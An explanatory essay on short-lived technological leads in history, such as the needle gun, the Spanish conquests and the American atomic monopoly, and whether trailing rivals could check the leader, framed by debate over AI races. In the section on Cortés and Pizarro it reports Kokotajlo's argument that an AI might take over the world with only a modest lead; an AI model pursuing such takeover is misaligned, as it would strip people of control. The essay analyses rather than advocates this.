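# Short-lived technological leads in history and whether trailing rivals could check the leader

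## What a technological lead is and what it means to check a leader

A state, firm or other group has a technological lead when it can do something with a technology that its rivals cannot yet do, or can do it better or on a larger scale. The group in front is the leader, and a rival behind it is a follower. Both words apply to one technology at a time. The Soviet Union tested an atomic bomb four years after the United States did, but put a satellite into orbit four months before it. A group holds a monopoly when it is the only one that has the technology. The United States held one in atomic bombs from 1945 to 1949, and China's in silk lasted more than two thousand years, according to the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2014) in *Superintelligence*.

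Leaders have used their leads to win wars and capture markets, but followers have often hindered them while still behind. A check is anything a follower does or has, short of defeating the leader, that stops the leader from getting what its lead would otherwise give it.

Writers on artificial intelligence have taken up the subject because AI systems now help build their successors, and some expect that process to put the leader beyond its rivals' reach. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) sets out that argument and replies to it, including that rivals would find countermeasures or steal the technology. The best open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download and run, have trailed the best closed ones by about four months on average since January 2026, according to measurements by the research group Epoch AI.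 People disagree about how much of an advantage that lead gives.

### Time lag and capability gap

A follower's distance from the leader can be measured as a time lag or a capability gap. The time lag is how long ago the leader had the capability the follower has now. The capability gap is how much more the leader can do than the follower at the same moment. Suppose that a leader's capability, however it is measured, doubles every year, and that a follower makes the same progress exactly one year later.

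| Year | Leader | Follower | Time lag | Capability gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 1 | 1 year | 1 |
| 2 | 4 | 2 | 1 year | 2 |
| 3 | 8 | 4 | 1 year | 4 |
| 4 | 16 | 8 | 1 year | 8 |
| 5 | 32 | 16 | 1 year | 16 |

The follower is no further behind in time, but the gap is sixteen times what it was. If both sides had instead added two units a year, the gap would have stayed at two. Bostrom pictures two cyclists climbing a steep hill, one some way behind the other. When the first crosses the top and starts down the far side, the distance between them grows, although the second may be no further behind in seconds.

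The gap in the table can also be measured as a ratio, which never changes because the leader is twice as capable as the follower in every row. Whether the ratio or the difference matters more depends on the contest. The ratio may matter most when two forces of the same kind meet head on, but a leader that wants to guard its own territory and occupy someone else's needs a surplus, which the difference measures.

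A lag can also shrink while the gap stays open. In *World Technology Usage Lags* (2006), the economists Comin, Hobijn and Rovito calculated how many years each country's income per head trailed that of the United States. Ireland's lag fell from 56 years in 1950 to 13 in 2000, and countries that began further behind tended to cut their lag by more. Yet studies that compare growth rates over the same calendar years find no general tendency for poor countries to catch up in income. Both findings can be true because a poor country may pass through a stage of development faster than the United States once did, but still grow no faster than the United States is growing now.

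### Looking backward and looking forward

Comin and colleagues define a follower's lag in using a technology as *t* − *τ*, where *τ* is the last year in which the United States had the same level of use per head as the follower had in year *t*. Uruguay's electricity production per head in 1990 matched the American level of 1949, a lag of 41 years. Spain had as many personal computers per head in 2002 as the United States had in 1989, a lag of 13 years. Where the American records skip years, the economists estimate *τ* by linear interpolation between the two nearest observations.

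Measuring a lag in years requires a long historical record only for the leader. Because the measure doesn't depend on a technology's own units, it allows comparisons between tractors and telephones. For the same reason, it doesn't measure the size of the gap. Lags of 41 years for electricity in Uruguay and 13 years for computers in Spain don't show which country's shortage did more harm.

The backward-looking lag is the time since the leader had what the follower has today. The forward-looking lag is the time the follower will need to reach the leader's present position. For a single event, the two are equal. The United States tested its first atomic bomb in July 1945 and the Soviet Union tested its own in August 1949, so the forward-looking lag at the first test and the backward-looking lag at the second were both 49 months, though nobody could have known the figure in 1945. For a technology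 that keeps improving, the forward-looking lag is longer if the follower is moving more slowly than the leader did over the same stretch. *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* (2026), for instance, puts the Chinese model Kimi K3 about five months behind looking backward, but estimates that Chinese laboratories will match the strongest American model of that spring some nine to eleven months after that model's release. A leader deciding whether to act before its advantage runs out needs the forward-looking lag, but it can only forecast that lag, whereas it can measure the backward-looking one.

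A country can have a technology without having much of it. *If Technology Has Arrived Everywhere* (2022) fits curves to the spread of 25 major technologies across 139 countries. Every country follows approximately the same curve, shifted sideways if the technology arrived late and downward if people there use less of it. Comin and colleagues argue that one must also ask how many computers and mobile phones producers in a country such as India have. They are replying to economists who have sometimes argued that technology lags must be short because those producers have them at all. Similarly, the first Soviet nuclear test ended the American monopoly but left the gap in usable weapons almost unchanged.

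### Four grades of check

Checks differ in how much they leave the leader free to do, and four grades of them recur in the historical cases.

A follower that cannot win may still deter an attack if it can do enough harm to the leader, or to something the leader values. This can take surprisingly little technology. In Bostrom's table of weapons programmes, North Korea acquires the fission bomb in 2006, sixty-one years after the United States, but the delay makes the bomb no less dangerous to a city within its range. *Evaluating Decisive Strategic Advantage*, an essay on how AI might confer world dominance, sets out several conditions for deterrence by retaliation. The follower's leadership must survive and be willing to give the order, some of its weapons must survive, and the damage must be of a kind the attacker minds. A leader removes the check if it can kill the follower's leadership,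 find every launcher, or shelter its own population behind missile defences.

A follower may also limit what the leader can demand. The leader keeps its advantage, and perhaps its ability to attack, but cannot use them to get the terms it wants. In 1946 the United States proposed to put atomic energy under an international agency and to end the great powers' veto over punishing violators. Stalin expected the American side to outvote him and refused, and his refusal stood even though he had no bomb.

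A follower may also make control so difficult that the leader wins the battles but is unwilling to bear the losses that governing would require. Mateusz, in a post for the research organisation Convergence Analysis, cites the American wars in Vietnam, Afghanistan and Iraq as failures of this sort. Iraq fits least well, since the government that the United States overthrew never came back. His most extreme case is North Sentinel, an island in the Bay of Bengal where a few dozen to a few hundred people with stone-age tools have driven off every attempt at contact. As Mateusz partly concedes, outsiders have little to gain there, so the island is better evidence of their indifference and scruples than of any limit on their power. Where this kind of check does work, it usually comes after the population has already suffered the invasion.

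Finally, the follower may end the lead by acquiring the technology itself or by finding a countermeasure, a cheaper device or practice that cancels the advantage without matching it. Bostrom describes imitation as a headwind that slows the leader and helps those behind. But a follower may fall so far behind that it cannot absorb what it sees the leader doing, or that the leader's newer inventions do not work with its own older equipment. Whether it can copy the leader depends on the gap at least as much as on the lag.

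A follower can reach these grades out of order. Guerrillas can make a country ungovernable even if they will never be able to build their enemy's aircraft. The Soviet Union ended the American nuclear monopoly in 1949, several years before it had the bombers, and later the missiles, that made nuclear retaliation against the United States a serious threat.

### Having an advantage, being able to use it, and choosing to

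A leader may hold back for reasons other than a follower. It may be unable to use its advantage in practice, or it may choose not to.

Leaders are often unable to use a technological lead, because they must first turn the invention into equipment, produce enough of it, and have people who know how to use it. *The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2025) points out that if AI spread gradually through economies, as the technologies of the Industrial Revolution did, the state that led in developing it would not necessarily gain a decisive military advantage. *Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) considers the related view that military strength depends mainly on having large numbers of the most important weapons, such as drones. On that view, a leader with slightly better designs but too few factories could not use its lead.

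Bostrom lists several reasons why a human organisation might choose not to use even an overwhelming advantage. States seldom risk everything for a small chance of a huge gain. Their leaders may believe that some acts are wrong whatever the result, or may be unsure what would follow. Members of a group that seizes power also have to fear each other, because if sixty people out of a hundred can disenfranchise the other forty, then thirty-five of the sixty can do the same to the remaining twenty-five. A conqueror also loses lives and money, as the United States would have even when it alone had the bomb.

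The dominant term in the AI debate, "decisive strategic advantage", includes these distinctions. By Bostrom's definition, a project or state has such an advantage when its technological and other advantages are "sufficient to enable it to achieve complete world domination". This is a very high threshold, because the advantage must hold against everyone at once. The definition concerns only ability. Bostrom treats it as a further question whether the holder would form a singleton, a world order with a single decision-making agency at the top.

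*Evaluating Decisive Strategic Advantage* argues that the definition of a decisive advantage should take account of the actor's will. It gives the example of a germ that would kill 99 per cent of humanity and spare a chosen few. A terrorist group might release it but a democracy never would, so the essay counts an advantage as decisive only if the actor could plausibly bring itself to use it. This definition is sensible for predicting what a particular government will do, but it causes problems when judging whether followers could check a leader. An election or a coup can change a leader's will overnight without changing its weapons, and a rival that survived because of the leader's scruples would appear to have protected itself. The leader's restraint counts as the follower's doing only to the extent that the follower caused it, for instance by making an attack more harmful to the leader.

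A leader can also do a great deal without reaching Bostrom's threshold. Mateusz distinguishes an advantage that only improves a country's negotiating position, one that would win it a war with heavy losses, and one that would let it impose its values everywhere by means it found morally acceptable. A single follower that can reliably deter attack is enough to keep a leader from complete world domination, but it may not protect anyone else. Many peoples have lost their land or their independence to leaders who were nowhere near dominating the world.

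### The selection problem

Those peoples are also the ones most likely to be missing from the evidence. A society has to survive for some time as an independent power before anyone calls it a rival, so societies that a leader overran within a few years seldom appear in lists of rivals who caught up. Suppose that in sixty of a hundred encounters between a leader and a follower, the leader conquers the follower within a decade, and that thirty of the other forty followers eventually match the leader's technology. A historian who studies only long rivalries will conclude that three in four followers catch up, when the true figure is three in ten.

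For six technologies over which the superpowers competed in the twentieth century, from the fission bomb to missiles with several warheads, Bostrom finds lags of one to sixty months. He infers that a few months to a few years is typical of strategically important projects. But these are lags between the leader and its nearest pursuer, for technologies that the pursuer did eventually develop. France got the fission bomb fifteen years after the United States and China nineteen, and most states have never built one.

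In *Superintelligence 7* (KatjaGrace, 2014), an online reading group's discussion of a chapter by Bostrom, participant Joshua Fox proposed the Spanish conquests of Mexico and Peru as real cases of decisive strategic advantage, because a few hundred men had twice overthrown a large empire. Others replied that epidemics and large numbers of local allies had contributed much to the victories, so the dispute was over how much credit technology deserves. Whatever the answer, neither the Aztec nor the Inca state lasted long enough to copy Spanish steel and ships, so neither can be included in a count of how long followers took to match the leader.

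Historians probably also miss some successful checks, which is an error in the opposite direction. When a deterrent works, no war happens, and historians can rarely show that the leader would otherwise have attacked. Nobody can count these cases, though researchers can at least look for conquered societies by name.

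## Leads that were used before rivals caught up

The Aztec and Inca empires are the best-known states to fall to a technological leader before they could copy its technology, but narrow leads have also decided wars between neighbours of similar wealth. In each case the leader had to use its advantage to make a lasting gain, such as destroying the follower's army or capturing its capital, before the follower adapted.

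### The needle gun in 1866

In June 1866 Prussia and Austria went to war over which of them would dominate Germany. Prussia won so quickly that people called it the Seven Weeks' War. *International analysis of battlefield performance in the Austro-Prussian War, 1866–1870* (Bennett, 2022) reports that London's *Morning Post* had thought Austrian troops might be occupying Berlin within a month.

Prussian infantry carried the Dreyse needle gun, a bolt-action rifle loaded at the rear of the barrel. Prussians could reload lying down, while Austrians had to push powder and bullet down the muzzle, normally standing up. Estimates of the difference in firing speed vary. The reference publisher EBSCO gives five or six rounds a minute for the Prussians and two or three for the Austrians. Miller's *Technology and War* puts the Prussian advantage at six to one, which would mean most Austrians fired only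 one shot a minute.

In the first major action, at Náchod on 27 June, Austria lost about 5,700 men and Prussia about 1,100. The decisive battle came at Königgrätz on 3 July, where some 220,000 Prussians fought a slightly smaller army of Austrians and Saxons. Prussia lost about 9,000 killed, wounded and missing. Counts of Austrian and Saxon losses, including prisoners, range from 31,000 to about 45,000.

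Prussia had adopted the needle gun in 1841, and British officers tested it around 1850 but rejected it as too complicated and delicate. Austria, France and Britain all kept their muzzle-loaders into the 1860s, according to Understanding Society's *The Franco-Prussian War* (2009). Austria had even fought beside Prussia against Denmark in 1864, and one of its generals remarked afterward that Prussian officers worried their men would run out of ammunition. Prussia's rivals were therefore about twenty-five years behind, but the gap in capability was small for much of that period because the factories produced the rifles slowly. Only 90 Prussian battalions had the needle gun in 1855, but by 1866 the army had 270,000 of them.

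Austrian tactics widened the gap. After losing to French bayonet charges in 1859, the Austrians adopted charges in large, dense columns, while the Prussians moved in small companies and spread out before contact. Bennett argues that Austria's weaknesses matched Prussia's strengths almost exactly. Austria's allies Bavaria and Hanover provide a rough comparison. They fought more defensively, in lines, and generally suffered less humiliating defeats against the same enemy. The Austrians had the advantage in artillery, and their guns held up the Prussian advance at Königgrätz for much of the morning.

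Prussia also had a lead in railways, and its chief of staff, Helmuth von Moltke, knew it would not last long. In his *Memorandum on a Possible War between Prussia and Austria* of 2 April 1866, Moltke wrote that Prussia could use five railway lines to assemble its army on the border in 25 days. Austria had one line into Bohemia and needed 45 days to assemble 200,000 men, or about 30 if Bavaria let it use the Bavarian line. Moltke therefore urged the government to decide on war before Vienna did and "if possible, right now".

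The Prussian government waited until May to mobilise, and by Königgrätz the two armies were almost equal in size, so Prussia lacked the numerical advantage Moltke had hoped for. But the railways had helped it bring three separate armies to the frontier. The Austrian commander, Ludwig von Benedek, had a chance to attack them one at a time but hesitated, and the last of them struck his flank on the afternoon of the battle. HistoryNet's review of Geoffrey Wawro's history of the war quotes him on the "awful ineptitude" of the Austrian staff. The needle gun might have mattered much less if that staff had been better.

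### France's better rifle in 1870

Napoleon III of France stayed out of the war of 1866 partly because his army had muzzle-loaders and the same tactics as Austria's. France rearmed within four years. Its new Chassepot rifle had more than twice the range of Prussia's needle gun, which was inaccurate beyond 200 metres, according to TheCollector's *The 3 Key Battles That Decided the Franco-Prussian War*. The French also gave up assault columns for trenches. They inflicted heavy casualties when war came in July 1870, but by 2 September the emperor had surrendered with an entire army at Sedan.

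France had overtaken Prussia in rifles but fallen behind in artillery. Prussia had improved its steel breech-loading guns, made by Krupp, and its methods of using them. Those methods had been so poor in 1866 that foreign observers saw little to learn from them. Bennett describes French writers who praised the Austrian gunners instead, and an official lecture that recommended using artillery at 600 to 1,200 metres. Other writers rejected the small Prussian companies because they thought they would cause disorder. One proposed that strong men carry bulletproof shields of steel or aluminium at the edges of the column.

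France was also slower to organise. The German armies were ready to fight within eighteen days, according to Aspects of History's *The Franco-Prussian War & the Road to the Great War*, while the French railways quickly fell into disorder, according to Understanding Society. France had copied the most visible part of the Prussian system but lost the war before it could see what else it needed.

### The Spanish conquests and their explanations

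In 1519 Hernán Cortés landed in Mexico with about 500 men, 13 horses and a few cannon. Two years later he held the capital of an empire of several million people. Francisco Pizarro entered the Inca empire in 1532 with 168 soldiers and reached its capital, Cuzco, within about a year. Kokotajlo (2020), in *Cortés, Pizarro, and Afonso as precedents for takeover*, uses these cases to argue that a small force can conquer a large region with technology and cunning that are better than its enemies' but "not that much better". He infers that an AI might take over the world without godlike technology.

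The Spaniards had a great deal of help in defeating the Aztecs. Cortés took the Aztec emperor hostage, but in mid-1520 the people of Tenochtitlan, the capital, rose and drove the Spaniards out with heavy losses, despite the Spaniards' steel, horses and guns. Cortés made his final assault in May 1521 with about 1,000 Spaniards and, by Kokotajlo's figures, 80,000 to 200,000 local allies, many of them from peoples who resented Aztec rule. Smallpox had also swept through the region since the first defeat. Spanish weapons helped to take the city this time, but the alliance had grown and the epidemic had spread in the same few months, so the comparison with 1520 can't show which of those two changes mattered more.

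Pizarro arrived in Peru at the end of a civil war and during an epidemic. He ambushed the emperor at a meeting, took him hostage, and gave orders through him. Later the Spaniards ruled through Manco Inca, who escaped and led a rebellion that wiped out four columns of Spanish reinforcements. By then the Incas had begun to learn how to fight cavalry, but they were trying to retake their capital, and some of their own people were fighting for the Spaniards.

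Kokotajlo thinks the conquests depended on experience as well as equipment. He doubts that 500 local warriors, given all of Cortés's weapons and trained to use them, would have conquered Mexico. In his view, the Spaniards also had better strategy and diplomacy because they had practised. They had earlier conquests to learn from, and Pizarro could imitate Cortés, whereas nobody in either empire had dealt with such invaders before.

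Several readers objected that disease was the main cause of the conquests. Kokotajlo replied that even if an epidemic cut an empire's strength by 90 per cent, the invaders would still have beaten enormous odds. The critics answered that losing so many people not only shrinks a state but also destroys its chain of command, so it stops working. Kokotajlo added a caveat that such conquests might need a time of chaos, then withdrew it after reading three long histories of the subject.

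His best evidence against the disease explanation is his third case, Afonso de Albuquerque, who seized a string of Indian Ocean ports for Portugal by 1513. Afonso usually had about a thousand soldiers, no epidemic helped him, and some of his opponents had more cannon. But he wanted ports rather than empires, and at sea, where Portugal's lead was greatest, he could choose where to attack. He also failed to take Aden, at the mouth of the Red Sea.

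Kokotajlo also says that the conquistadors had few failures compared with their successes. But Pánfilo de Narváez, whom the governor of Cuba had sent to arrest Cortés in 1520, landed in Florida in 1528 with about 300 men, and only four survived. He found no emperor to seize or large alliance to join there.

The technological gap in the Americas was also probably large. The Aztecs and Incas had no steel, horses, guns or ocean-going ships. The conquests are good evidence that a few hundred people with a large lead can take over a divided empire, but weaker evidence that a slight lead would be enough, or that any lead would work against a united empire.

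### Omdurman and Adwa

By the 1890s European armies had the Maxim gun, which used its recoil to reload and fired several hundred rounds a minute. On 2 September 1898 Herbert Kitchener's Anglo-Egyptian army of about 26,000 met some 50,000 soldiers of the Mahdist state at Omdurman, across the Nile from Khartoum. The Mahdists attacked over open ground in daylight. Kitchener's men killed around 10,000 of them and lost about 50, and the Mahdist state collapsed.

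The Maxims were only part of the reason. Artillery and river gunboats opened fire at longer range, much as British steamers had in China's Opium Wars, and the infantry had modern magazine rifles. Kitchener had also built a railway across the desert to supply the army. His enemies had thousands of rifles, many captured from Egyptian forces in the 1880s, but most were older weapons with poor ammunition.

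Ethiopia was better prepared because its emperor, Menelik II, had spent years buying modern rifles from European dealers and governments, including Italy's, which hoped to make Ethiopia a protectorate. On 1 March 1896, at Adwa, about 100,000 Ethiopians, most of them with firearms, fought an Italian army of fewer than 20,000. They killed more than 6,000 troops on the Italian side and captured several thousand more. In October, Italy recognised Ethiopia's independence.

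Menelik needed enough imported weapons for his much larger army to fight at the same range as the Italians, but he didn't need to make rifles or match Italy's arsenal. Adwa and Omdurman also differed in other ways. The Ethiopians outnumbered their enemy by more than five to one and the Mahdists by about two to one. The Italian commander advanced at night with poor maps and let his brigades drift apart, while Kitchener kept his army together with its back to the river. Adwa shows that a trailing country could defend itself with weapons it bought, but not that the same rifles would have saved the Mahdists if they had still attacked the way they did at Omdurman.

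### A lead wasted at Ypres

On 22 April 1915, near the Belgian town of Ypres, German troops opened more than 5,000 cylinders of chlorine and let the wind carry the gas over the French trenches. The defenders had no masks. Many died and the rest fled, leaving a gap several kilometres wide in the Allied line.

The German high command had treated the attack largely as a trial and had not assembled the reserves to exploit a breakthrough. The advancing soldiers were also wary of walking into their own gas. They gained a few kilometres before nightfall, and Allied troops then closed the gap. Within days the Allies were issuing improvised cloth masks, and better ones followed. On 25 September, five months after the first attack, the British released chlorine at Loos, where in places the wind blew it back over their own men.

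Germany had a monopoly on poison gas, but its enemies could soon copy the weapon and could protect themselves even sooner with pieces of cloth. Germany used the gas before it was ready to take advantage of the surprise. Prussia had more room for error with the needle gun, because its rivals had already known about the gun for decades and had no such simple way to protect their infantry.

### Why a closing window can lead to war

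If a leader has a real advantage, the follower could in principle concede what the leader would win by fighting, and both would avoid the losses of a war. In *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995), the political scientist Fearon gave reasons why they may still fight.

A leader may be unable to prove its strength without weakening it. Before the war of 1904, Russian leaders were almost certain they could beat Japan, while the Japanese chief of staff gave Japan an even chance if it attacked at once. Russia would not have believed a claim that Japan's army was better than it looked, and if Japan had explained how it planned to win, it would have helped Russia prepare. Germany could not have used its chlorine gas as leverage in a negotiation without giving the Allies time to make masks.

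The other reason applies even when both sides have complete information. A follower that is catching up may promise not to exploit its future strength, but nobody can make it keep the promise. The leader may then start a preventive war because it expects the rival to be stronger later. Fearon stresses that the leader may do this even if it doesn't fear a future attack. It may fear only the peace terms it would later have to accept.

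Suppose the two sides divide a prize worth 1 in every period. The leader would win a war now with probability *p*, but only with probability *q* after the follower catches up. War reduces the leader's gains by *c* in each period from then on, and the leader values a gain in the next period at *d* times the same gain today. Receiving 1 in every period is then worth 1/(1 − *d*) in total.

If the leader fights now, it can expect

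(*p* − *c*)/(1 − *d*).

If it waits, the most it can get in the first period is the whole prize. After that, the follower will leave it only what it could get by fighting then, which is *q* − *c* per period. Waiting is therefore worth at most

1 + *d*(*q* − *c*)/(1 − *d*).

The leader prefers war when the first amount is greater than the second, which simplifies to

*p* − *dq* > (1 − *d*)(1 + *c*).

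The formula holds as long as *q* is at least *c*. If *q* is smaller, the follower can take the entire prize without provoking a war, so the leader's later share is zero rather than the negative value the formula would give. Fearon subtracts the cost of war once instead of in every period, but his condition is equivalent.

For a leader with a 90 per cent chance of winning now (*p* = 0.9) and a discount factor of 0.8, war now is worth 0.8/0.2 = 4 if the cost of war, *c*, is 0.1. Waiting is worth the same when *q*, the leader's later chance of winning, is 0.85, so the leader prefers war if it expects its chance to fall below 85 per cent. If *c* is 0.6, war now is worth only 1.5, and the threshold for *q* falls to 0.725. Although the cost of war has risen sixfold, a fall of 18 percentage points in the leader's chances is enough to make it attack. The higher cost deters the leader so little because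 it also weakens the leader's position later, since a follower that knows how much the leader would suffer in a future war can demand more in the meantime.

That result depends on who sets the terms after the follower catches up. In Fearon's model, the follower sets them and keeps everything the two sides save by not fighting. In *War as a Commitment Problem*, Powell (2006) instead lets the declining leader make the offers and keep the saving, and assumes that war destroys a fixed share of the prize. When both sides care almost as much about the future as the present, a war that destroys a tenth of the prize is worth fighting only if the leader expects its chance of winning to drop by more than about 11 percentage points. A war that destroys half or more is never worth fighting. A follower that can threaten great damage is therefore much safer in Powell's model than in Fearon's.

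Both versions assume that the two sides agree on the odds and care only about average results, that the winner keeps the whole prize permanently, and that power shifts once, by a known amount. They also assume that no third party can enforce a deal. Real leaders seldom know *q*, and may not know *p* either, as the forecasts of 1866 show. Powell shows more generally that bargaining fails when power shifts by more in one period than the two sides would save by keeping the peace. A follower that catches up in small steps may therefore never give the leader a good enough reason to attack, even if it eventually catches up completely. Fearon points out that a rising state may also have reason to give away some sources of its future strength.

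Few of the leaders described here seem to have attacked because they expected to be overtaken, although the historian A. J. P. Taylor, whom Fearon quotes, held that every war between the great powers from 1848 to 1918 began as a preventive war. The Spaniards wanted gold and land and had no reason to think that the Aztecs would soon have cannon. Moltke's argument about railways comes closer, but his advantage would have lasted only days and would have returned with the next mobilisation. Fearon treats this advantage of striking first as a separate problem. Powell shows that it works in much the same way, because a state that keeps talking gives its rival the chance to attack first. The model better fits the case that some Americans made for attacking the Soviet Union before it could build an atomic arsenal.

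## Why the United States did not turn its atomic monopoly into control

During its atomic monopoly, from 1945 to 1949, the United States also had the world's largest economy and strongest navy. Yet it did not conquer the Soviet Union or force it to stop building a bomb. American leaders had fewer usable weapons than most people supposed, and they kept their advantage small through choices such as sending most of their soldiers home.

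### Bombs, aircraft and crews

Throughout the monopoly, American war plans always called for more bombs than the country had. *The Soviet Union versus the United States*, by the political scientist Paul Avey, gives the stockpile for each year. *The Foundations of a New World Order*, by the political scientist Mark Bell, reports how many bombs the plans called for.

| Year | Bombs in the stockpile | Bombs the planners wanted |
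|---|---|---|
| 1945 | 2 | at least 123 |
| 1946 | 9 | no fixed number |
| 1947 | 13 | 34, for 24 cities (plan Broiler) |
| 1948 | 50 | 133, for 70 cities (plan Trojan) |
| 1949 | 170 | 220, for 104 cities (plan Offtackle) |

The figure of 123 comes from the War Department's *Atomic Bomb Production* (1945). Air force planners estimated that 39 bombs would put the fifteen most important Soviet cities out of action. They added ten for enemy air bases within reach of America and ten for battlefield targets, for a total of 59. They expected to lose 35 per cent of the bombers and some of the surviving crews to miss, so only 48 per cent of the bombs would hit their targets. They would therefore need 123 bombs (59 divided by 0.48). By the same method, destroying all 66 cities on their list, along with the air bases and battlefield targets, would have taken 466. Leslie Groves, the general who ran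 the bomb project, thought these numbers were excessive because a city could stop functioning without being totally destroyed. At the time, the government had no approved programme for producing more bombs.

Bomb production was slow after the war. According to the historian James Abrahamson, scientists went home and technical problems threatened to close part of Hanford, where reactors made the plutonium. A witness recalled that President Truman "looked grim and gray" when he learned in 1947 how small the stockpile was.

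The military also could not keep the bombs ready to drop. Abrahamson explains that the batteries of the standard Fat Man bomb took a day to charge and had to be recharged after three days, and crews had to remove the casing to do it. The plutonium core gave off enough heat to soften the explosives around it within hours, so crews had to insert it at the last moment. The device that started the chain reaction contained polonium, which loses half its strength in about four months. In 1948 a crew of 39 needed nearly two days to assemble one bomb, and all the crews together could finish only two a day. At that rate, the 133 bombs in the Trojan plan would have taken more than two months to assemble, although the air force planned to drop them in about thirty days. By January 1949 there were seven qualified assembly teams.

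Until mid-1948 only 30 to 35 bombers could carry the bomb, all of them B-29s in a single group in New Mexico. They couldn't reach Soviet targets from the United States and return, so they needed bases abroad. *Atomic Cowboys* (Battle, 2026) describes British runways that were too short for the B-29s and only one suitable runway in the Cairo–Suez area. Air force leaders privately accepted that some crews would have to fly one-way missions.

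The crews were also inaccurate. General Curtis LeMay took over Strategic Air Command, the long-range bomber force, in October 1948 and ordered a simulated attack. No crew hit the target. In half of the 303 bombing runs, the bomb would have landed more than 10,100 feet from the target, too far for a Hiroshima-sized weapon to destroy it.

### What the planners expected from a war

American planners expected to lose the first part of any war with the Soviet Union. They thought the Red Army could overrun continental Europe in two to six months. Their strategy accepted the early loss of Western Europe and East Asia, according to Condit (1996) in *The Joint Chiefs of Staff and National Policy*, an official history. American and British troops would retreat to Britain and the Middle East. Bombers would then attack Soviet industry with atomic bombs, much as they had attacked Germany with conventional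 ones, while the United States raised an army to return to Europe. In the version the Joint Chiefs approved in December 1949, campaigns like those of 1944 and 1945 would decide the war, according to the historian Holloway in *Nuclear Weapons and the Escalation of the Cold War, 1945-1962*.

Bell quotes the historian Marc Trachtenberg, who writes that American policymakers still considered eventual victory over the Soviet Union certain because the United States could keep producing bombs and bombers after a war began. But Western Europeans would first have had to live through a Soviet occupation and a second liberation.

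In 1948 the defence secretary, James Forrestal, asked what the planned atomic attack on the Soviet Union would achieve. A committee of two officers from each service, including Harmon and Rice, answered in May 1949 with *Evaluation of Effect on Soviet War Effort*. They estimated that bombing seventy cities would temporarily reduce Soviet industrial capacity by 30 to 40 per cent, and might kill 2.7 million people and injure another 4 million. Oil refining would suffer most, and fuel shortages would eventually slow the Soviet army, but they would not stop its first advances into Western Europe and the Middle East. The officers concluded that the attack would not by itself make the Soviet government surrender or seriously weaken its hold on the population, and that it would make most Soviet citizens more willing to fight.

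The committee was told to assume that every bomb would reach its target area and that half would fall within 3,000 feet of the aiming point. If bombing errors follow a normal distribution, about 98 per cent of the bombs would then land within 7,000 feet, which planners in 1945 took to be the radius of destruction at Hiroshima. With the accuracy of LeMay's crews, only 28 per cent would have landed within that distance. The forecast of industrial damage was therefore probably too high for the force that existed in 1949.

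The forecast about morale rested on much less evidence. The Joint Chiefs called it an informed opinion on a controversial matter. They also expected the damage to the oil industry to be worse than the overall figure suggested. But the Soviet Union had not surrendered in its recent war against Germany despite losing some 27 million people, about ten times as many as the committee expected the bombs to kill.

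Harmon and colleagues called the bomb the only way to do serious damage quickly, and they wanted the United States to be ready to deliver as many bombs as possible. A year later, when the stockpile was larger, the National Security Council's *NSC 68* still called it doubtful that destroying every planned target would make the Soviet Union ask for terms.

### Who controlled the bomb

Some of these weaknesses followed from political decisions. In 1946 Congress gave the bombs and the plants that made them to a civilian body, the Atomic Energy Commission, although the president could order it to hand weapons to the armed forces. The commission's secrecy hampered military planning. According to Battle, the officers who drew up the Broiler war plan assumed they would have at least 100 bombs, but the commission had barely 50 by June 1948.

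Truman also refused to say in advance when he would use the bomb. In September 1948, during the Soviet blockade of Berlin, he approved the National Security Council's *United States Policy on Atomic Warfare* (NSC 30). It told the armed forces to plan for atomic war, left the decision to use the bomb to the president, and advised against deciding either way in advance. The council feared that public debate would make Soviet leaders doubt American resolve and frighten Western Europe, which relied on the bomb for protection. Truman told Forrestal that he prayed he would never have to make such a decision again, but that nobody should doubt he would if he had to.

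This policy prepared the country for a war that the Soviet Union might start. It gave American diplomats little leverage for demanding concessions, and Holloway finds that Truman never explicitly threatened the Soviet Union with the bomb. In September 1945, Secretary of State James Byrnes reportedly told the Soviet foreign minister that he would pull an atomic bomb out of his hip pocket if the minister kept stalling, but no policy supported the remark.

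### The Baruch Plan

The United States also offered, under certain conditions, to give up its monopoly. In June 1946 Bernard Baruch, a financier whom Truman had sent to the United Nations, proposed an international authority that would own or manage every dangerous stage of atomic production and could inspect any country. No great power could veto the punishment of a violator. The United States would dispose of its bombs, but only once the controls were working. The Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, proposed the opposite order, in which all countries would first ban the bomb and destroy any they had, then work out controls.

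Each proposal asked one side to take most of the risk. Baruch's plan would have required the Soviet Union to let in inspectors and give up its own project while the United States still had bombs. If the agreement had then collapsed, only the Americans would have known how to build more. Gromyko's plan would have required the United States to destroy its bombs before anyone could check whether the Soviet Union was making some. This is a commitment problem like the one Fearon describes, because no outside power could have made either side keep its word.

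Stalin expected to be outvoted and refused the Baruch Plan, and by May 1948 the United Nations commission discussing it had concluded that further talks were pointless. The National Security Council blamed the Soviet Union, Poland and Ukraine, which had opposed the majority. It did not mention that the majority's plan would have preserved the American lead in knowledge for as long as it lasted. The Baruch Plan came closer than any other American policy of these years to stopping other countries from building bombs, but it depended on their consent.

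### The case for preventive war

Some people wanted the United States to attack, or at least threaten to, while it alone had the bomb. The philosopher Bertrand Russell argued that it could use its temporary superiority to insist that every other country disarm. The mathematician John von Neumann favoured an early attack. Trachtenberg, whom Bell cites, found similar arguments among prominent journalists, senators and senior officers.

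*Planning for Preventive War, 1945–1950* (Gentile 2000) shows how some officers presented a first strike as self-defence. General Orvil Anderson argued that an enemy committed an act of war by building a force meant to destroy America. In December 1947 the board that evaluated the atomic tests at Bikini recommended that the country revise its idea of aggression so that it could strike before an enemy did significant damage. The Joint Chiefs agreed that Truman should consider the change and marked the relevant paragraphs for him. Forrestal pointed out in a covering letter that these paragraphs concerned a law that would make it the president's duty, after consulting the cabinet, to order an atomic strike to prevent an atomic attack.

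These proposals differ, though Gentile treats them all as support for preventive war. Anderson's argument would justify attacking a country because it might be dangerous in several years. The Bikini board was mainly worried about a surprise attack, and a government could follow its advice and still wait until it saw the enemy preparing to strike.

Truman rejected preventive war, writing in his memoirs that "You don't 'prevent' anything by war except peace." According to Gentile, preventive war never became official policy partly because it was unclear what would justify an attack (hostile speeches, for example, or a first Soviet test), and partly because it went against an American ideal of never striking first. The United States also had few bombs to fight a war with, and would probably have lost its allies in Europe, at least for a time.

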